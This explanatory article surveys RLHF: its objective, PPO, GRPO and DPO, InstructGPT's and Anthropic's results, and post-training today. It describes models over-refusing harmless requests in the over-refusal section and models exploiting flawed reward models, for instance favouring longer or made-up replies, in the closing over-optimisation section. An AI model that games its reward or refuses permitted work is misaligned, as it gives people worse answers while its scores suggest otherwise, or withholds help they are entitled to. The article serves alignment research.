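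Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer response A to response B, and the reference model is equally likely to produce either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces A 70% of the time, matching the labellers' split. At β = 0.1, it produces A more than 99.9% of the time. A small β can therefore make the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers, even if the reward model has measured that majority correctly.

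### One update of proximal policy optimisation

Developers can't calculate π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 replies of just ten tokens. Instead, developers sample replies from the policy and use an algorithm to adjust the policy based on the replies' rewards. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had introduced in 2017. One PPO update goes as follows.

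1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token it picked. Zheng and colleagues generated 128 replies at a time.

2. The reward model gives each complete reply one score. The program also subtracts a charge at every token, equal to β times the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gave it 0.1, the charge is 0.69β. If the policy's probability was the lower one, the charge is negative and works as a small bonus. Averaged over many replies, the total charge per reply is β times the KL divergence.

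3. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what the reply went on to earn and this prediction is the token's advantage. If the value model predicted 0.5 and the rest of the reply earned 1.2, the advantage is 0.7. This estimate is noisy, because it depends on everything the policy happened to write afterwards. Developers usually reduce the noise by blending in the value model's own later predictions, which makes the result depend more on those predictions being right.

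4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, up to a limit. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by the one recorded in step 1, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 stops getting a push once it reaches 0.12, and a bad one stops at 0.08. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the limit does not apply and the algorithm can bring it back.

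5. The value model trains on the same replies to make its predictions closer to the rewards that followed.

6. After a few adjustments, usually between one and four according to Lambert, the program discards the batch and the updated policy writes new replies.

The limit in step 4 restrains how far the policy moves from its state at the start of each batch, so many small updates could still add up to a large change. The KL penalty in step 2 restrains the policy's total drift from the frozen reference model. Of the restraints Zheng and colleagues tried, only penalties on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy (how spread out its probabilities are) kept training stable over a long run.

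PPO uses a lot of memory and compute because it needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Newer algorithms, such as DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drop the value model. The policy generates several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. Every token in a reply then gets the same advantage, even if some parts of the reply are better than others.

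### The pretraining term

InstructGPT's objective had a third part. After ordinary PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues therefore mixed in text from the original pretraining data and added

γ × average log π(pretraining text)

to the objective, where γ sets the weight. This is the next-token goal from pretraining, which rewards the policy for still being able to predict ordinary documents. It greatly reduced the losses on the public tests, and labellers liked the model's replies about as much as before. The model the researchers call InstructGPT is the version with this term, so preferences were not the only thing it was trained on.

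The KL penalty wasn't enough to prevent the losses because it applies only to replies to the customers' prompts, and a model can stay fairly close to the reference there while changing more elsewhere. But change on those prompts is related to change elsewhere. Lambert describes experiments from 2026 by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who trained models on new tasks and measured how much the models forgot of old ones. The KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicted the forgetting very closely. Reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because the model learned from text it was already fairly likely to write.

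### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π* gives the best policy for a given reward. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to give the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward part is still Z(x), but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. Putting the result into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy π in place of π*, gives

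−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

This is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to replies already in the dataset, so developers can train the policy directly on comparisons, much as they would in supervised fine-tuning.

The three-reply example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logs of the optimal-to-reference ratios, calculated before rounding, are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These equal the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z, which is 0.77. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so the policy's log ratios give the same prediction for every pair as the reward model. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers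 to this result.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so DPO gives each reply in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. Each step makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the rejected reply higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

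DPO is much simpler in practice than PPO because it needs no reward model or value model, and the policy generates no text during training. Developers can also calculate the reference model's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory. In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Its simplicity let many more people experiment with preference training, and Meta used it for Llama 3.

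The main drawback of ordinary DPO compared with PPO is that the policy gets no feedback on its new replies. In PPO, if the policy develops a bad habit, the reward model may give the resulting replies a low score. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often of replies from other models, so the policy's new habits never appear in them. Developers also lose a separate scorer for picking the best of many replies, although the policy's own probability ratios can serve as a substitute.

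DPO can also lower its loss in unintended ways, because the loss depends only on how the chosen reply's probability changes relative to the rejected reply's. Suppose that in the three-reply example, labellers have compared only replies 2 and 3, and chose reply 3. Training might lower reply 3 from 0.10 to 0.08 and reply 2 from 0.30 to 0.03. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12, even though the chosen reply has become less likely and reply 1, which has the lowest reward, has risen from 0.60 to 0.89. Comparisons that included reply 1 would correct this, but a real prompt has far more possible replies than labellers can compare. Lambert reports that in practice the probabilities of both replies often fall, though how much harm this does is unclear.

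DPO and PPO share the same ideal solution, so their results differ because of limited data and imperfect training. Lambert concludes from several controlled comparisons that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, and that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm. Online versions of DPO lose some of the method's simplicity but recover some of the feedback that standard DPO lacks, because the current policy generates new replies and another model usually provides fresh preferences for them.

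### What the objective rewards

The objective rewards replies that the reward model predicts the labellers would prefer under their instructions, and penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Accuracy raises the reward only to the extent that labellers noticed and favoured it. If OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labellers to put truthfulness before helpfulness when labelling the training data, as it did for the final evaluation, the same objective would have produced a different model.

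The reward is a function of the prompt and the reply, with no variable for the person asking, so the same reply scores highest whether a doctor or a frightened patient typed the question. The average reward also depends on which prompts the developer collected, so a mistake on a rare kind of request lowers it very little. Of the customers' prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data, about 46% asked the model to generate text such as a story, and only about 15% were questions to answer. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

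A reward model can also mispredict which reply labellers prefer. Zheng and colleagues looked at the comparisons on which their reward models disagreed most with people. In one, the prompt was "Who is Zou Kai?" in Chinese. People preferred the reply that correctly described him as an Olympic champion gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The other reply was longer, wrongly said he was born in Hunan in 1981, and called him the most successful gymnast in Chinese history. The reward model gave the invented biography a much higher score, so training against that model would have made the false reply more likely.

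## What RLHF changed in deployed chat models, and its place in training now

InstructGPT's results are old, but they are still the standard evidence for what RLHF does to a commercial model. The baseline was GPT-3, from 2020.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's reply to GPT-3's 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, when both models had 175 billion parameters. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, when placed before the prompt, would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The best text they found reduced this to 71%. Even with that text, the largest GPT-3 lost to the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

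These figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Comparing InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning better isolates the effect of RLHF. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of standard language tasks, and InstructGPT beat both of the resulting models nearly four times out of five. The researchers attribute this to the collections' emphasis on tasks a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

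The test prompts came from people who were already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the reply should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a document, labellers found made-up content in 21% of InstructGPT's replies and 41% of GPT-3's. The gains were less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, which uses human ratings, they call the improvement small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the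 same size. They also used automatic metrics, and they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, for pointing out that these overstated the gains.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for a respectful reply. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues say this may be their models' greatest limitation.

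InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and worse when the prompt asked it to be respectful. The researchers used pairs of sentences that an unbiased model would find equally likely. This measure counts any firm preference between the two sentences as bias, whether or not the preference is stereotyped, so the worse score may only mean that the model had become more certain.

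Some of the remaining faults probably came from the labelling. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. The researchers suspect that the model hedges like this because they instructed labellers to reward replies that admitted uncertainty.

Researchers call the losses that RLHF caused on public tests an alignment tax, and worry that large losses would tempt developers to use the model without RLHF. With pretraining text mixed into its RLHF training, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but remained behind on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.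 However, mixing in pretraining text may bring back bad behaviour that the text contains.

### A helpful and harmless assistant

A few months after InstructGPT, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's attempt to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and saw two replies at every turn. In one task, they asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. Training then treated the less harmful reply as the better one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness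 comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. For the last five weeks or so, they retrained the models roughly weekly and had the workers chat with the new versions.

The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind, choosing the wrong reply much more than half the time. This makes sense because the reply that does what the user asked is usually the better one in a helpfulness conversation, but the worse one when the user wants help robbing a bank.

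Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved this problem. The reward model's input includes the prompt, so it can learn to score compliance higher in one case and a polite refusal higher in the other. Larger reward models did better on both kinds at once and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could get harmful replies far more easily from a chat model trained only for helpfulness than from one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The second model was still very helpful. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

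Anthropic's results on the alignment tax were more encouraging than OpenAI's. RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher than before when prompts had no worked examples and about the same when prompts included them. RLHF also improved the programming test scores of models already trained on code, presumably because they followed instructions better. Size is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the companies' results, since OpenAI reported losses in work with models of up to 175 billion parameters. The two companies also used different training methods and mostly different tests.

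### Over-refusal

Training a model to be harmless can make it less useful. Bai and colleagues warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm leads to "safe" replies that don't address what the person needs. When a model declines a harmless request, developers now call this over-refusal.

A reward model can learn over-refusal even if every label is reasonable. In red-teaming data, many prompts ask for something harmful, and the better reply is often a refusal. The reward model may learn to react to alarming words instead of to the harm, and then score a refusal highly when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Comparisons on ordinary requests correct this, but only for the kinds of request the developer thought to include.

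Another weakness of Anthropic's data was that each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the conversations tended to get worse. This was useful for exploring bad behaviour but gave the model few examples of handling a difficult conversation well. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommend that people mostly choose the better reply instead.

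Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports very low rates of over-refusal on requests related to the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. These rates cover only the models' own refusals. Fable 5 also has separate classifiers, programs that detect requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over.

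These classifiers make their own mistakes. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, another current model. A biology student whose question is blocked may not know or care which system was responsible, but the difference matters a great deal to the developer, because better preference data for the chat model would not reduce a classifier's false alarms.

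### Human preferences beside verifiable rewards

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, outlines how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with a variety of reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

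OpenAI notes that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Suppose an accurate but unwelcome reply scores 1 for correctness and 0 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0 for correctness and 1 for approval. If training adds the weighted scores, the accurate reply gets the higher total only if correctness has the larger weight. A developer can therefore change what the model learns by adjusting the weights, without collecting new comparisons.

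In November 2026, Lambert divided post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following. Preference training, which includes RLHF, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known one or running tests on code. It needs no reward model or labeller to judge each attempt.

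RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards have different weaknesses. In a March talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) says the main difficulty for RLHF is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. For verifiable rewards, the main difficulty is getting the skill to carry over to other tasks. He describes verifiable rewards as exact, which slightly overstates their accuracy. A program can pass its tests and still contain a bug, and faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right number. A correct solution also earns full reward even if no student could follow it, so developers still need another way to judge the quality of explanations.

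Three well-documented models illustrate how the balance has changed. The figures are mostly from Lambert:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts | About 1 million examples | Over 100,000 reasoning examples, then about 800,000 mixed examples |
| Preferences | 33,000 prompts with ranked replies | About 1 million pairs | Reward models for general requests, in the final stage |
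| Verifiable rewards | None | About 10,000 prompts | The main reinforcement learning stage and part of the final one |

Human preferences supplied the entire reward in InstructGPT, whereas DeepSeek R1 used preference training at the end to refine the model, alongside further training on reasoning problems.

Reinforcement learning is also taking up a larger share of total computing. For R1 it used 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of what pretraining had used, and Lambert reports rapid growth since then. In his March talk, he said that most of the shift was towards verifiable rewards, and that work on human preferences continued but was developing far more slowly and getting less of the industry's attention. AI models now produce much of the feedback that people still call human.

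Some 2026 recipes divide training further. The developer trains separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to learn from all of them. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. Preference training may shape only some of these specialists. Laboratories are far from agreeing on this approach, though, and Lambert finds that recipes vary more as more methods become available.

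### What companies disclose

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was open about how it had used RLHF, but companies are now much less specific about how they train their strongest models. Lambert writes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not published the full process.

Anthropic's June 2026 card is more than 300 pages long, but its general description of training takes up less than one. Anthropic says there that the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make it behave according to the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should think and act. The company also says it hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so people still choose between replies for Anthropic. It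 doesn't say in these passages whether those choices train a reward model, how many it collects, or how that number compares with the number of AI labels.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI about the release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) later reviewed the card for Anthropic's November models and found no meaningful differences in the summary of training. OpenAI's 2025 account gives more detail about the kinds of reward but omits their weights and the amount of human data behind them.

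Because of this secrecy, nobody outside the companies can say what share of a current Claude or GPT model's behaviour comes from human comparisons. Outsiders can still show that RLHF had a large effect on InstructGPT, or study its role in an open model such as Tülu 3.

### Polish or safer behaviour?

One view is that RLHF mostly adds polish. In a well-known version of this view, the 2023 paper LIMA argued that models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches them which format to use with people, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests.

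Some of InstructGPT's results fit this view well. Its smallest version presumably knew far less than the largest GPT-3, yet labellers preferred its outputs, so they must have been rewarding how the model used its knowledge. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. The training seems more likely to have brought out existing abilities than to have taught the model French from a few examples.

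Lambert argues that calling this superficial underrates it. One of his examples is a person panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and tells them to choose one or two points for people to remember. The replies differ mostly in style, but the warmer one is probably more useful to someone who is panicking.

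His other evidence is about post-training in general. When the Allen Institute for AI changed only the post-training of its small OLMoE model, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Models can also learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Neither result isolates RLHF, and the second comes from verifiable rewards. Lambert thinks post-training draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, a view he calls the elicitation theory, though he doubts that it fully describes models with very heavy reinforcement learning. On RLHF itself, he seems to disagree with LIMA mainly about how much training it takes to draw those abilities out.

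The best evidence that RLHF makes models safer is Anthropic's 2022 comparison of two models, because they differed mainly in their preference data. The model whose data included red-teaming comparisons was much less harmful. Anthropic repeated this finding in *Constitutional AI* (2022), then replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. Crowdworkers supplied both the training data and the test, so this is weaker evidence of safety against determined attackers.

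The result is also consistent with the idea that models get their knowledge from pretraining. A model that declines to help plan a robbery may have as much information about banks as it did before RLHF. RLHF changes how likely the model is to use that information for a given request, and whether the likelihood rises or falls depends on the comparisons used in training. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first, and the model became more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It seems fair to credit RLHF with the safer behaviour in Anthropic's experiment, but not to assume that RLHF by itself makes models safer.

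In current products, other safeguards make RLHF's contribution harder to see. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. The company fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and planned to address the rest in training for later models. For cybersecurity and biology, it relies heavily on the classifiers. Fable 5 is available to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but they have the same weights, so any difference in what they will help with comes from safeguards outside the model.

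## What happens when a model is trained too hard against its reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it, and harder training produces more overrated replies. Scores then keep rising without quality improving, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

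In the earlier three-reply example, the reference model gives the replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the score of 2 is a mistake because reply 3 is fluent but made up, and is worth no more than reply 1. The true values are then 0, 1 and 0, so a policy's average true value equals the probability that it gives reply 2.

| Policy | KL divergence | Predicted reward | True value |
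|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Always reply 3 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0 |

Light training moves probability from reply 1 to replies 2 and 3, so true value and predicted reward both rise. As β shrinks further, probability also moves from reply 2 to reply 3. True value peaks at a β of about 1.1, while predicted reward keeps rising. Below a β of about 0.56, the policy is worse than the reference model it started from, but a developer who watches only predicted reward would not see the decline.

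### Measuring the decline

Finding that peak for a real model would take many human judgements, because people would have to assess new replies at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

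They tried two methods. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n replies to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation improves the replies, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. According to these formulas, best-of-n sampling has lost its entire gain by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning by the time it is about seven times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and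 it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways a reward model's score can be misleading. If the score is the true reward plus ordinary random noise with the same spread as the true reward, half of any predicted gain is real, so this noise alone never makes the replies worse. The decline in quality probably comes mostly from replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so well past the point where it helps.

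Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty is part of the standard objective, but in these experiments it acted much like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A stronger penalty can still help a policy that has passed its peak, because moving back along the curve raises the score.

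The gold model's choices count as correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes that human labellers would make.

### What additional comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the value of more data, apart from a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

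√min(log M, K).

The argument starts from a simplified world in which each possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and only some of those are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other reply, so at most they let a policy choose the best of the relevant ones. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws, averaging about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. For m draws, this average is at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the log M in the rule.

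The KL limit works similarly. Choosing the best of n replies produces a KL divergence of about log n, so a limit of K allows a choice among roughly e^K replies. The smaller limit determines the gain. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method of using the comparisons can beat this bound, and that a policy can come within a constant factor of it if the pairs are suitably chosen, even when the labels are noisy.

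To test how the gain depends on M, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They ran best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies to each, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a line in log M 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M itself 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √log M. The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

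When data is the limit, increasing the number of comparisons M from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises √log M by only about 22%, because the natural logarithm grows from 9.2 to 13.8. At $1 to $10 per comparison, the bill grows from between $10,000 and $100,000 to between $1 million and $10 million. Doubling √log M from its value at 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 of them. If log M is the better rule, the hundredfold increase raises it by 50%, which is still a small gain for a hundred times the cost. When the KL limit is the smaller one, more comparisons bring no improvement until the developer lets the policy move further.

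These figures indicate the shape of the curve but are not a forecast. A million comparisons is beyond the tested range, and the fitted lines include a constant, so the measured gain need not rise by exactly 22%. No people supplied labels, and the researchers did not train a policy but only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool. They also used the gold model to find the best n for each reward model, whereas a developer would have to pay for more human judgements to do that.

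The theory also assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which replies are good, so it applies to collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Comparisons that cover a new language or target a known weakness could help much more.

### Length as the best-measured case

Reply length is easy to count, so researchers can check how much of a rise in reward comes from longer replies. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons of long answers to questions, PPO increased the average reply from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared rewards only among replies of similar length, 2% of the gain remained. The share was 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions labelled by upvotes.

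The 2% figure is rough because few replies from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share on WebGPT was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues also discarded the reward model and rewarded replies only for approaching a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, an automated judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length reward did slightly better than the reward model.

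The automated judge's possible bias towards long replies doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the judge preferred the longest of eight replies from the starting model only 48% of the time, even though these replies were longer than those of the model trained on length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped the length-trained model by ruling out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

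The reward model's preference for longer replies was hard to remove. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer replies did not win more often than shorter ones eliminated the preference, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped PPO from learning on two of the three datasets.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

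Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it also leads to over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As they let the models move further from the reference model, the win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Some models peaked after a quarter of the training data and got worse from then on.

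Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but the best-of-n formula fitted them about equally well. The smallest model over-optimised most. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length explained only part of it.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the weakness in DPO's loss described earlier: the loss doesn't directly limit the probability of replies that nobody has compared. Suppose one labeller prefers reply 1 to reply 2 and another prefers reply 2 to reply 1. If the policy starts out giving both replies the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever their probabilities are equal. The policy can give each a probability of one half, or it can give almost all the probability to a third reply that no labeller has read and split the rest equally between the first two.

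Online DPO brings back a separate judge, whose errors the policy can exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train policies to write stories and rated the policies with a larger gold model. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on a chess-style scale, then fell to 501 by the end of the run.

The judge in that run wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the policies trained with them were rated lower in seven of eight matched comparisons. This is further evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor way to choose a reward model. It is less clear whether the higher-rated policies wrote better stories. A different automated judge preferred them in only 42 of 80 cases, and in one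 setting 94% of the higher-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

In one case from the same experiments, the KL penalty held back improvement. With a judge that gave only verdicts, reducing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 378 to 1,122. A developer who strengthens the penalty at every sign of trouble can lose a great deal of real improvement.

### Combining several reward models

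If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any score on which they disagree. In the three-reply example, suppose a second reward model correctly gives reply 3 a score of 0 and agrees with the first on the others. Averaging the two scores gives reply 3 a 1, level with reply 2. Taking the lower score gives it 0, which removes the error. But if both models make the same mistake, the lower score is still 2.

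In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the models' scores by taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even when a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. With PPO, the rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

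A gold model supplied the labels in that experiment, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They found that combining reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Their reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet more than half the time, two from separate pretraining runs ranked a different reply highest out of 16. Combining models from separate pretraining runs worked better than combining models that shared one, but it is far more expensive.

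Some errors were common to every model. Summarisers trained for quality became too wordy, those trained for factual accuracy became too brief, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As a developer adds reward models, their independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the best one for their average score, but any bias they share remains in that average. If the comparisons favour long replies, every reward model trained on them is likely to learn the same preference.

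### Limiting the reward

Reward shaping changes the score before training uses it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reply from the reference model. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that labellers would prefer the new reply to the reference one. Raising the gap between the scores from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01. The policy therefore gains little reward from reaching extreme scores, which are also the least reliable.

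In the three-reply example, shaping the rewards against reply 1 changes them from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. This raises the policy's true value at β = 0.5 from 0.27 to 0.37. But shaping keeps the replies in the same order, so with a small enough β the policy still gives reply 3 almost every time.

After one pass of ordinary PPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, replies had more than doubled in length, and an automated judge preferred them to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time, after adjustment for length. That rate was 70.8% with the shaped reward and 60.7% with a reward model made by averaging the weights of five. A method designed to separate length from quality failed completely, and its replies grew to four times their original length.

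Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaping does little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. On one of the four base models they tested, ordinary PPO never collapsed and shaping made little difference.

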